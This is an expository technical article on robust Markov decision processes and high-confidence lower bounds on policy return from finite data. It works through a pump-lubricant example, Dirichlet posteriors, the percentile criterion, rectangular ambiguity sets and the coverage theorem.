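# High-confidence return guarantees for robust Markov decision processes trained on finite data

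## What is a robust Markov decision process, and why does finite data call for one?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Each decision earns an immediate reward and leads to the next situation with known probabilities. The model is standard in operations research and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. In practice nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so people estimate them from records. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best plan can be very sensitive to errors in the estimate.

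A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible ones, and the goal is to find the plan that does best under the least favourable one. The idea goes back at least to Satia and Lave (1973). Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui independently developed the form that most later research uses.

### Planning when the probabilities are known

For example, a water company operates a pump with two states, running and broken. While the pump is running, the operator chooses each week among three actions, greasing it with lubricant A, B or C. The reward is 1 for a week that starts with the pump running and 0 otherwise. A broken pump stays broken. The transition model $P^\star$ gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. Suppose the three lubricants are in truth equally good, each keeping the pump running for another week with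 probability 0.8.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its return is the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\rho(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in week $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much less a reward counts with each week of delay. In the pump example, $\gamma = 0.9$.

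Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. Write $v(s)$ for the best return obtainable from state $s$. The best return from today is today's reward plus the discounted best return from wherever the process lands tomorrow, which gives the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\big(r_{s,a}+\gamma\,p_{s,a}^{\mathsf T}v\big)$$

The vector $p_{s,a}$ holds the next-state probabilities for state $s$ and action $a$, so $p_{s,a}^{\mathsf T}v$ is the expected value of the next state. For the pump, $v(\text{broken})=0$ and $v(\text{running})=1+0.9\times0.8\times v(\text{running})$, which gives $v(\text{running})\approx3.57$. In larger problems, a computer uses value iteration, a form of dynamic programming that starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Starting from zero, the running pump's value becomes 1, 1.72 and 2.24 in the first three iterations and converges to 3.57.

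### Planning from a fixed log

In the batch setting, the planner does not know $P^\star$ and cannot run further experiments. It has only a log of past transitions, each a triple $(s,a,s')$ of state, action and next state. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give medical care, agriculture and robotics as fields where experiments cost too much or take too long. They take the rewards as known and assume only that $P^\star$ generated the next state in each record, so the earlier operator may have chosen the actions in any way.

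The obvious way to estimate $P^\star$ is to count outcomes. If the pump kept running in 9 of the 10 weeks in which the operator used lubricant A, the estimated probability that it keeps running with A is 0.9. Doing this for every state and action gives a nominal model, which is the single best estimate of $P^\star$. The planner then solves the Bellman equation as if the nominal model were true.

This overstates the return. Suppose the pump's log covers 10 weeks of each lubricant. The three observed frequencies scatter around 0.8, and the planner picks the lubricant with the highest. Across random logs of this size, the highest frequency averages 0.90 and the planner's forecast return averages 6.19, but the operator actually gets 3.57 whichever lubricant the planner picks. The forecast is too high in 76% of logs and too low in only about 3%. In 29% of logs, at least one lubricant has an observed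 frequency of 1, so the planner predicts that the pump will never break and forecasts a return of 10.

Part of this gap would exist even with only one lubricant to choose from. The return, $1/(1-0.9p)$, curves upward in $p$, so overestimating $p$ by 0.1 raises the forecast more than underestimating it by 0.1 lowers it. With one lubricant, the average forecast is 4.36, which is 0.79 too high. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates*, derived closed-form approximations for the bias and variance that an estimated model introduces into value estimates, and checked them on the mailing histories of a mail-order catalogue firm.

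The rest of the gap, from 4.36 to 6.19, arises because picking the option with the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happened to err upward. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased on its own. In their example, quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Equally good options are an unfavourable case, because the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results in a *Correction to* the paper, but this pattern remained.

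More data helps (with 100 weeks of each lubricant, the average forecast falls to a little over 4), but real problems have little data for each state and action. An MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions in each has $A^S$ deterministic policies. Errors also spread from state to state, because an inflated value in one state enters the Bellman equation of every state that can lead to it.

### Ambiguity sets and the worst case

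The robust approach keeps the nominal model but surrounds it with an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, the set of transition models that the planner treats as plausible. The planner then solves a max-min problem:

$$\hat\rho=\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\pi,P)$$

The maximising policy is the robust policy $\hat\pi$, and $\hat\rho$ is the robust return. If $\mathcal P$ contains $P^\star$, then $\hat\rho$ cannot exceed the true return of $\hat\pi$, so a planner can report $\hat\rho$ as a lower bound on that return.

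A common way to define the set, and the one that Petrik and Russell use, is to allow for each state and action every distribution within a given distance of the nominal one:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{\,p:\ \lVert p-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1\le\psi_{s,a}\,\}$$

The nominal distribution is $\bar p_{s,a}$, the distance adds up the absolute differences over all next states, and the radius $\psi_{s,a}$ sets the size. With only two next states, a radius of 0.4 lets the probability of staying in operation move by 0.2 in either direction. (The 0.4 is for illustration. Choosing a radius that earns a stated confidence is a statistical problem of its own.)

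Suppose the log shows 9 good weeks out of 10 for lubricant A, 8 for B and 7 for C. Planning on the nominal model selects A and forecasts a return of 5.26. The robust problem uses the worst plausible probabilities, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which give returns of 2.70, 2.17 and 1.82. The planner still picks A but now reports 2.70, which is below the true return of 3.57.

Robust planning can also change which lubricant is chosen. If the log held 100 weeks of lubricant B, 80 of them good, a much smaller radius would suffice for B. At a radius of 0.12, B's worst plausible probability of a good week is 0.74 and its robust return is 2.99, which beats A's. The nominal planner would still choose A, based on only ten weeks of data.

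In a problem with many states, the robust counterpart of the Bellman equation does this calculation state by state. The robust Bellman operator turns a vector of values $v$ into a new one:

$$(\mathfrak L v)(s)=\max_{a}\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\big(r_{s,a}+\gamma\,p^{\mathsf T}v\big)$$

For the distance above, we can solve the inner minimum by moving up to $\psi_{s,a}/2$ of probability onto the next state with the lowest value, taking it from the next states with the highest values first.

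Iyengar proved that the operator is a contraction, so applying it to two value vectors shrinks the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. This is because if two vectors differ by at most $d$ in every state, the bracket changes by at most $\gamma d$ for any fixed $p$ and $a$, and neither the minimum nor the maximum can widen that difference. Repeated application therefore converges to a single vector $\hat v$ with $\mathfrak L\hat v=\hat v$. Averaging $\hat v$ over the distribution of starting states gives $\hat\rho$.

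Robustness adds a modest amount of computation. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui measured the distance between distributions by relative entropy, a standard choice. Their robust algorithm needs only a factor of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ more computation than ordinary value iteration to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum.

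### Rectangular sets and why they are tractable

The robust Bellman operator takes a separate minimum for every state and action, which is valid only if the worst distribution for one pair can belong to the same model as the worst distributions for all the others. A set of models with this property is called rectangular. Formally, it is a Cartesian product, $\mathcal P=\times_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}$, so choosing any one distribution from each $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ gives a model in $\mathcal P$. Iyengar's proof of the robust Bellman equation uses this property at one step, to split the worst case over the whole future into a worst case for the next transition and, inside it, a worst case for everything after. The split works because the choice of distribution for the next transition doesn't restrict the choices for later ones.

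Suppose a pump has two working states, new and worn, and damp air helps a new pump but harms a worn one. The planner does not know whether the site is damp. At a damp site, the weekly survival probabilities are 0.9 when new and 0.5 when worn. At a dry site, they are 0.6 and 0.8. The uncertainty set has these two members and is not rectangular. Taking the minimum separately in each state would combine 0.6 with 0.5, which matches neither site. A rectangular set containing both members must also include that combination, which makes the worst-case estimate more pessimistic but easier to compute.

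Without rectangularity, finding the worst model in a general set is NP-hard even when the policy is fixed, a result that *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.) The best policy may also have to randomise and depend on the whole history, whereas a rectangular set always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

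*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the construction behind the hardness result. It has only one action, so the difficulty comes entirely from the set of models. These models depend on $n$ unknown numbers between 0 and 1, which linear constraints link across states. A very large reward helps force the numbers to 0 or 1 in the worst case, and finding that case then amounts to solving an integer program, a standard hard problem.

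An *s*-rectangular set is less restrictive than a fully rectangular one. Its worst case is separate for each state but joint across the actions within that state, and dynamic programming still works. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that these two kinds of set are the only ones for which dynamic programming evaluates every policy correctly whatever the rewards. Some other sets work when rewards do not depend on the next state, but each can then be replaced by a rectangular set that gives the same answers.

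The pump's true probabilities do not change from week to week, but the robust Bellman operator allows a new worst case at every visit to a state. Iyengar showed that this does not affect the value of a stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, because the worst distribution is the same at each visit. He added that a planner facing a fixed unknown model would do better with a nonstationary policy. That remark looks wrong for the max-min problem with compact rectangular sets, where Grand-Clément and colleagues report that a stationary deterministic policy is optimal even when the model is fixed. This is because the worst distributions for every state and action, computed at $\hat v$, together form one model, which lies in $\mathcal P$ by rectangularity. Under that model $\hat v$ solves the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy, even one that uses the history,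 can achieve a return above $\hat\rho$.

### Priors, posteriors and the Dirichlet distribution

A nominal model can also come from Bayesian statistics instead of observed frequencies, and this approach describes the uncertainty as well. The planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible transition models that expresses what is known before the data, and uses the log to update it to a posterior. For a single state and action, the usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors with one positive parameter for each next state. The planner updates it by adding the observed counts to the parameters. The mean probability of each next state is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. In an example from Petrik and Russell, the prior parameters are (1, 1, 1) and the log holds 3, 2 and 5 transitions to three next states. The posterior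 parameters are then (4, 3, 6), with mean (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), compared with observed frequencies of (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

With independent Dirichlet priors, data on one state doesn't change the estimates for another, so the posterior for a state-action pair that never appears in the log is the same as its prior. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, consider hierarchical models more practical when the log is small compared with the number of states, because these models share information between states.

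For lubricant A, with 9 good weeks out of 10 and prior parameters (1, 1), the posterior mean is 0.83. Planning with this mean gives a forecast of 4.0 instead of 5.26, which is closer to the truth but still too high. The forecast is also still a single estimate with no margin for error. The full posterior provides a margin by assigning 89% probability to the range from 0.7 to 1, the same range that the radius of 0.4 gave for A.

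## What exactly does a high-confidence return guarantee promise?

A high-confidence return guarantee consists of a policy, a number $y$ and a confidence level. It states that the policy's true return is at least $y$ with that confidence. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the problem of finding the policy with the highest such number, which is known as the percentile criterion:

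$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[\rho(\pi,P^\star)\ge y \mid D\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the log, and the probability is taken over the posterior for $P^\star$. Their earlier conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, described a percentile criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain model.

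The pump log records 9, 8 and 7 good weeks out of 10 for lubricants A, B and C. With prior parameters (1, 1), the posterior for A gives a 95% probability that the weekly survival probability is at least 0.636, which corresponds to a return of 2.34. The same calculation gives 1.91 for B and 1.64 for C. If the operator must use one lubricant throughout, the percentile criterion selects A and $y=2.34$. The robust return we calculated for A with a radius of 0.4 was 2.70, but the posterior probability that A's return is at least that high is only 89%, so 2.70 does not qualify at the 95% level.

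The same problem has another name. The Value at Risk (VaR) of an uncertain quantity $X$ is the highest value that $X$ reaches or exceeds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\delta[X]=\sup\{t:\Pr[X\ge t]\ge 1-\delta\}$$

For a fixed policy, the largest admissible $y$ is the VaR of its return, so the percentile criterion amounts to maximising $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta[\rho(\pi,P^\star)]$ over policies (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023, *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*). VaR here describes how the expected return varies across plausible models, whereas in finance it usually describes how outcomes vary under a known model.

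The user chooses $\delta$. At $\delta=0.5$ the criterion maximises the median return, which is 4.29 for lubricant A. Behzadian and colleagues say that small values such as 0.05 are common in practice. Setting $\delta=0$ does not work with a Dirichlet posterior, because that posterior does not rule out any transition model. The worst case for the pump would then be certain failure in the first week, however long the log is.

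### The Bayesian and frequentist statements

The percentile criterion above is Bayesian. A frequentist guarantee reverses what is fixed and what is random:

| | Bayesian | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The log $D$ | The true model $P^\star$ |
| Random | $P^\star$, with its posterior distribution | $D$, generated by $P^\star$ |
| Guarantee | $\Pr[\rho(\pi,P^\star)\ge y\mid D]\ge 1-\delta$ | $\Pr_{D}[\rho(F(D),P^\star)\ge G(D)]\ge 1-\delta$ |

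In the frequentist version, the procedure $F$ turns a log into a policy, and the procedure $G$ turns the same log into a bound. The guarantee is defined in terms of procedures because a different log would have led to a different policy and bound. It also covers whichever policy $F$ picks, so $G$ has to account for the optimism that comes from picking the policy with the highest estimate.

In the rule that produced 2.70, $F$ picks the lubricant with the highest observed frequency, and $G$ reports the return for a probability 0.2 below that frequency. If all three lubricants keep the pump running with probability 0.8, then no log with 10 weeks of each makes the bound too high. If the probability is 0.7, the bound is too high in 8% of logs, and if it is 0.45, in 28%. Nobody knows $P^\star$, so a planner can claim 95% confidence only if the bound is too high in at most 5% of logs for every possible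 $P^\star$, and this rule doesn't meet that standard.

A Bayesian guarantee needs a prior and a frequentist one does not. However, Behzadian and colleagues warn that without a good prior the frequentist approach may need an excessive amount of data to give a useful bound. (Whether a Bayesian guarantee also holds in the frequentist sense is a separate problem.)

### What the guarantee does not cover

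The guarantee applies to the return, which is an average over chance outcomes, so a single run of one pump can earn less than $y$ even when the guarantee is correct. If the true survival probability is 0.8, the return is 3.57, well above 2.34, but 36% of pumps break within two weeks and earn at most 1.9.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses two experiments to distinguish two kinds of variation in total reward. In the first, we run the same policy many times in a single known MDP, and the total reward varies because of chance. In the second, we draw several MDPs from the posterior, run the policy many times in each, and compare the average total rewards. The percentile criterion deals only with the variation between these averages.

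In *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) consider this suitable when the user cares about a total over many instances, such as the inventory costs of many different supplies. A company with hundreds of pumps is in a similar position, because luck largely cancels out across the pumps, while a wrong estimate of the survival probability affects them all. A household with one pump has more reason to care about luck.

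The guarantee compares the policy's return only with $y$, not with the returns of other policies, so a policy that satisfies it may be far from optimal. Suppose lubricant A's true survival probability is 0.8 and C's is 0.95, but C failed more often in the log than expected. A's return of 3.57 satisfies the guarantee, although C would have earned 6.90.

A 95% guarantee does not bound the average return across models, because it puts no limit on how low the return can be under the other 5%. Suppose a policy returns 10 under 96% of the posterior and −1,000 under the remaining 4%. Then $y=10$ is a correct bound at the 95% level, but the policy's average return is about −30. In the pump example, the average return is 4.56, which is above the bound of 2.34.

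Both definitions assume that the model that generated the log still determines the return after deployment. If the water becomes more corrosive and the survival probability with lubricant A falls to 0.5, the return drops to 1.82. An ambiguity set that allows for estimation error may not allow for such a change.

### What a user does with the number

Petrik and Russell call this kind of bound a safe return estimate. When the estimate is low, they suggest that users might collect more data or keep the existing policy. Behzadian and colleagues add that users might choose another method to guide the decision.

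Suppose the water company knows from long experience that its present maintenance routine has a return of 2.0. Then $y=2.34$ is a good reason to switch to lubricant A. If the present routine has a return of 3.0, the company doesn't have the evidence to switch at the 95% level, but it shouldn't conclude that A is worse, because the posterior probability that A's return exceeds 3.0 is 82%. More data may settle the matter, since 90 good weeks out of 100 would raise $y$ for A to about 4.1. Whether to wait for it depends on what the trial costs and how much the company loses by keeping the wrong routine in the meantime.

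### A bound can be valid and useless

Neither definition requires $y$ to be informative. A pump that is running at the start earns 1 in its first week whatever happens next, so $y=1$ is a correct bound at any confidence level, even with no data. If we let $G$ use a random number, it could report 1 with probability 0.95 and a million otherwise, and still satisfy the frequentist definition at the 95% level.

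So a bound must be both valid and tight. It is valid if it holds with the stated probability, and tight if it is close to the highest number that would be valid.

Behzadian and colleagues give an example in which a single decision leads to one of three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (10, 10, 1), and the confidence level is 80%. A conventional ambiguity set gives a bound of −0.06, and a set whose shape they adapted to the rewards gives 0.16. Lobo and colleagues use the same example, obtain 0.025 from a conventional set, and report that the VaR itself is 0.17.

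The VaR is about 0.153, slightly below the bound of 0.16. The probability of the bad outcome exceeds 0.077 in 20% of the posterior, and $0.25-1.25\times0.077$ is about 0.153. The bound of 0.16 therefore holds with 78% probability instead of 80%, a discrepancy that could come from estimating the set with random samples. The two conventional bounds are valid but very loose. The user asked for 80% confidence, but the bound of 0.025 holds with 98% probability and the bound of −0.06 with 99.7%. A user who saw −0.06 might reject a decision whose expected reward is 0.19.

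### Why planners rarely compute the best bound

The tightest Bayesian bound is the optimal value of the percentile criterion, $y^\star$. Delage and Mannor proved that computing this value is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the transition model. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports the same result for general uncertainty about the rewards when the transitions are known.

A reformulation by Meraklı and Küçükyavuz helps show where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the posterior consists of 100 equally likely models and $\delta=0.05$. The planner may ignore any five of them, and $y$ is the policy's return under the worst of the other 95. The percentile criterion is therefore a robust MDP in which the planner also chooses the ambiguity set. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five models, and each leaves a robust problem that is itself hard, because a list of 95 complete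 models is generally not rectangular. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz use mixed-integer programming, which directly handles the choice of whether to ignore each model but can become slow as the problem grows. They also use a faster heuristic.

The best policy may also have to randomise. In their example there are two actions and two equally likely scenarios. One action costs 0 per period and the other costs 2, and the scenario determines which. At 90% confidence the planner cannot ignore either scenario, so committing to one action guarantees only that the total cost is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. Tossing a coin in each period halves this bound. Similarly, if the pump operator uses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 each week, $y$ rises from 2.34 to about 2.45, because the errors in the two estimates are independent. Randomising gives no such gain in a robust MDP with a fully rectangular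 set, since a deterministic policy is always optimal there.

Delage and Mannor found two special cases that are easier. One has known transitions and uncertain rewards that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Write $x_{s,a}$ for the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of each reward times its $x_{s,a}$, so it is also Gaussian, and its VaR is

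$$\mu^{\mathsf T}x-z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma x}$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 for $\delta=0.05$. The possible vectors $x$ satisfy a set of linear constraints, which makes this a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that commercial software solves efficiently. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that the result extends to elliptically symmetric distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) objects that the method needs the exact reward distribution as an input.

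The other case, with known rewards and a Dirichlet posterior for the transitions, is closer to the batch setting. Delage and Mannor solved this case approximately. They maximised an approximation to the policy's average return over the posterior, which adds a correction for the posterior variance to the return under the posterior mean. The resulting policy is within order $1/\sqrt{\delta N}$ of the best for the percentile criterion, where $N$ is the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair.

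With plenty of data, a policy that is good on average is also good at the percentile. The posterior's standard deviation shrinks on the order of $1/\sqrt N$, and by Chebyshev's inequality the percentile lies within $1/\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations of the mean. The result is uninformative if the log lacks even one state-action pair, because $N$ is then zero. The approximation is also not a convex function of the policy, so maximising it requires global search methods, which Delage and Mannor found to work well enough in their experiments.

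Changing the objective can also make the problem easier. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Bowling (2012) studied weighted averages of percentiles in which better percentiles never receive more weight than worse ones, such as the average over the worst 5% of models. For these objectives and a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can approximate the best policy in polynomial time. The result doesn't cover the percentile criterion, because that criterion puts all its weight on a single percentile and none on the worse ones.

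Most researchers keep the percentile criterion and maximise a lower bound on $y^\star$. A robust MDP provides such a bound when its ambiguity set contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes the exact problem as NP-hard and obtains a tractable lower bound by nesting quantiles inside the dynamic program instead of taking one quantile of the whole return.

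## Why does a set that contains the true model give a lower bound on return?

If the ambiguity set contains the true model, the robust return cannot exceed the robust policy's true return. The bound can therefore be wrong only when the set excludes the true model. If that happens with probability below $\delta$, the bound is also wrong with probability below $\delta$.

### The coverage theorem

Behzadian and colleagues state this as a theorem with a single assumption, which concerns the coverage probability, the probability that the set contains the true model:

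$$\Pr[P^\star\in\mathcal P]\ge 1-\delta$$

The conclusion is that $\hat\rho\le\rho(\hat\pi,P^\star)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof takes four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr\big[\hat\rho\le\rho(\hat\pi,P^\star)\big]
&=\Pr\Big[\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\pi,P)\le\rho(\hat\pi,P^\star)\Big]\\
&=\Pr\Big[\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\hat\pi,P)\le\rho(\hat\pi,P^\star)\Big]\\
&\ge\Pr\big[P^\star\in\mathcal P\big]\\
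&\ge 1-\delta
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of $\hat\rho$. The second drops the maximum because $\hat\pi$ attains it. The third holds whenever $\mathcal P$ contains $P^\star$, because a minimum over $\mathcal P$ is at most the value at any member of $\mathcal P$. The bound is therefore correct at least as often as $\mathcal P$ contains $P^\star$. The last line holds by assumption.

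The minimum in the second line exists if the set is compact, because the return is continuous (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). For other sets, we can replace the minimum with the greatest lower bound, and the third line still holds.

The proof works for both the Bayesian reading of the probability, where $P^\star$ is random, and the frequentist reading, where the log is random. The third line only compares two events, and coverage implies a correct bound in either case.

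The proof works for any set that contains the true model with the required confidence, whether or not the set is rectangular. For example, the set with just two models, one for a damp site and one for a dry site, qualifies if the planner is 95% sure that the site matches one of them. The proof also doesn't need a union bound, the rule that the probability of any of several failures is at most the sum of their probabilities. Petrik and Russell had used that rule in an earlier version for rectangular sets, where each state-action pair's set misses with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$, so the probability that any of them misses is at most $\delta$.

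Without rectangularity, $\hat\rho$ can be too hard to compute exactly, and an approximation keeps the guarantee only if it is no higher than $\hat\rho$. A local search for the worst model may stop at a model that is not the worst, which gives a value above $\hat\rho$ that the theorem does not cover. Enlarging the set until it is rectangular is safe, because a larger set contains the true model at least as often and its minimum return is no higher.

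The planner can take other shortcuts and still report a valid bound. If rewards are never negative and value iteration starts from zero, the values rise towards the robust value function, so the planner can stop early. The policy can also be slightly suboptimal, provided that the planner reports that policy's own worst-case return.

By the theorem, the true return of $\hat\pi$ is at least $\hat\rho$ with probability $1-\delta$. This makes $\hat\rho$ an admissible value of $y$ in the percentile criterion for that policy, so it cannot exceed the policy's Value at Risk or the optimum $y^\star$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the same argument for losses. If a set covers a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability, the worst loss over the set is at least the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of the loss.

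Some researchers assume coverage instead of deriving it from data. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes a limit on the distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities for each state and action. The robust value is certain to be a lower bound on return only if that limit is correct.

### Choosing the policy from the same data

The planner uses the log twice, first to build the set and then to choose the policy. This looks like the pump case, where picking the lubricant with the highest estimate produced optimistic forecasts.

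Suppose the planner computes a separate lower bound for each of the three lubricants, and each bound is too high in 5% of logs. The planner picks the lubricant with the highest bound and reports that bound. If the lubricants are equally good, the reported bound is too high whenever any of the three is, which happens in 14% of logs. The 5% error rate applies to a lubricant chosen in advance, but the planner chose after seeing the bounds.

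The robust bound doesn't have this problem. If the set contains $P^\star$, then

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\pi,P)\le\rho(\pi,P^\star)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

and this includes whichever policy the planner goes on to choose. Petrik and Russell prove their guarantees in this form, with "for every policy" inside the probability:

$$\Pr\big[\hat v^{\pi}\le v^{\pi}\ \text{for every }\pi\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

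Here $v^\pi$ is the vector of the policy's true values in each state, and $\hat v^\pi$ is the vector of its robust values. The separate bounds for the lubricants satisfy only a weaker statement, in which each policy has its own 5% of bad logs. In the robust version all policies share the same bad logs, so choosing among policies cannot add more bad logs. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) calls a set statistically "good" if it gives bounds that hold for all decisions at once with the required probability as the sample grows. The paper obtains such sets from confidence regions by the same reasoning.

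Letting the planner choose among three lubricants requires a larger set. For the set to contain the true probabilities of all three in 95% of logs, each lubricant's interval can miss in only about 1.7% of them, so each interval must be wider than it would be for one lubricant alone. Once the set is built, the planner can choose a lubricant in any way. If a manager overrules the planner and picks lubricant C, the worst-case return for C is still a valid lower bound on C's true return. The company can also change the rewards after seeing the log, for instance by adding the cost of lubricant, because coverage depends only on the transition model.

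In the frequentist reading, this freedom does not extend to choosing the set. Suppose a planner builds ten different sets from one log, each with 95% coverage, and reports the highest of the ten robust returns. The reported bound may come from a set that does not contain the true model, and the chance that at least one of the ten sets leaves it out can be well above 5%. The Bayesian statement still holds after this kind of choice, because each of the ten sets, including the one the planner picks, contains 95% of the posterior probability given this log.

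### The Bellman version

For rectangular sets, Petrik and Russell also prove a lemma that asks for less than coverage. Fix a policy $\pi$ and write two versions of the Bellman operator for it, a robust one and a true one:

$$(\hat T^{\pi}v)(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,\pi(s)}}\big(r_{s,\pi(s)}+\gamma\,p^{\mathsf T}v\big),\qquad (T^{\pi}v)(s)=r_{s,\pi(s)}+\gamma\,(p^\star_{s,\pi(s)})^{\mathsf T}v$$

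The robust values satisfy $\hat v^\pi=\hat T^\pi\hat v^\pi$ and the true values satisfy $v^\pi=T^\pi v^\pi$. The lemma is that if $\hat T^\pi\hat v^\pi\le T^\pi\hat v^\pi$ in every state, then $\hat v^\pi\le v^\pi$ in every state. The rewards on the two sides cancel, so the condition becomes

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,\pi(s)}}p^{\mathsf T}\hat v^{\pi}\le (p^\star_{s,\pi(s)})^{\mathsf T}\hat v^{\pi}\quad\text{for every state }s$$

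To prove the lemma, let $d=\hat v^\pi-v^\pi$ be the amount by which the robust values exceed the true ones. The lemma's condition means that $\hat v^\pi$ is at most $T^\pi\hat v^\pi$ in every state. If we subtract $v^\pi$ from the first and the equal vector $T^\pi v^\pi$ from the second, the rewards cancel and leave

$$d\le\gamma P_\pi d$$

The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the true transition probabilities under $\pi$. Let $m$ be the largest entry of $d$. Each entry of $P_\pi d$ is an average of the entries of $d$, so none exceeds $m$, and therefore $m\le\gamma m$. Since $\gamma<1$, $m$ cannot be positive, and the robust value is nowhere above the true one. (Petrik and Russell reach the same conclusion by multiplying by the inverse of $I-\gamma P_\pi$, which has no negative entries.)

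The lemma gives a bound from every starting state at once, whereas the coverage theorem concerns the return from one distribution of starting states. This fits a known property of rectangular sets. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that a policy's robust value in each state is its lowest value there under any model in the set, even if the set is only *s*-rectangular.

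Coverage implies the lemma's condition for every vector of values, but the lemma requires it only for $\hat v^\pi$. Suppose the observed frequencies of three next states are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the radius is 0.2, and the robust values of the three states are 0, 0 and 1. The worst distribution in the set gives the third state a probability of 0.4, so the robust expected value is 0.4. If the true distribution is (0.45, 0.05, 0.5), it is 0.3 away from the observed frequencies and lies outside the set. Its expected value is still 0.5, because the error only moves probability between two states with the same value. This is above 0.4, so the condition holds.

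The condition also applies only to the actions that the policy takes. In the pump example, a radius of 0.4 gave survival probability ranges of 0.7 to 1 for lubricant A, 0.6 to 1 for B and 0.5 to 0.9 for C. With independent priors, the posterior probabilities of these ranges are 89%, 88% and 87%, so the set contains the true model with probability 68%. The coverage theorem therefore guarantees the bound of 2.70 with only 68% confidence. But the robust policy uses only lubricant A, so the bound holds whenever A's survival probability is at least 0.7, which has a posterior probability of 89%.

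This calculation treats the policy and its robust values as fixed, which they are once we know the log. In the frequentist reading, the planner might have chosen B or C from a different log, so their intervals still matter.

### A sure action and a risky one

A single decision shows how coverage and validity can differ. A safe action always returns 0.5. A risky action returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it has succeeded in 60% of past trials. The true success rate is unknown, and the goal is a lower bound on return that holds with 95% confidence.

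Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true mean. It gives an interval around the observed rate that contains the true rate in at least 95% of logs. The interval's half-width is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for $n$ trials. With 20 trials this is about 0.30, so the success rate could be as low as 0.30, and the robust policy takes the sure action and guarantees 0.5. With 500 trials the half-width is about 0.06, so the lowest rate in the interval is 0.54, and the robust policy takes the risky action and guarantees 0.54. If the observed rate stays at 60%, the policy switches to the risky action at 185 trials.

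The table shows what happens for several true success rates.

| Trials | Interval | True success rate | In the interval? | Action | Guarantee | True return | Bound correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.10 | No | Sure | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.60 | Yes | Risky | 0.54 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.70 | No | Risky | 0.54 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.52 | No | Risky | 0.54 | 0.52 | No |

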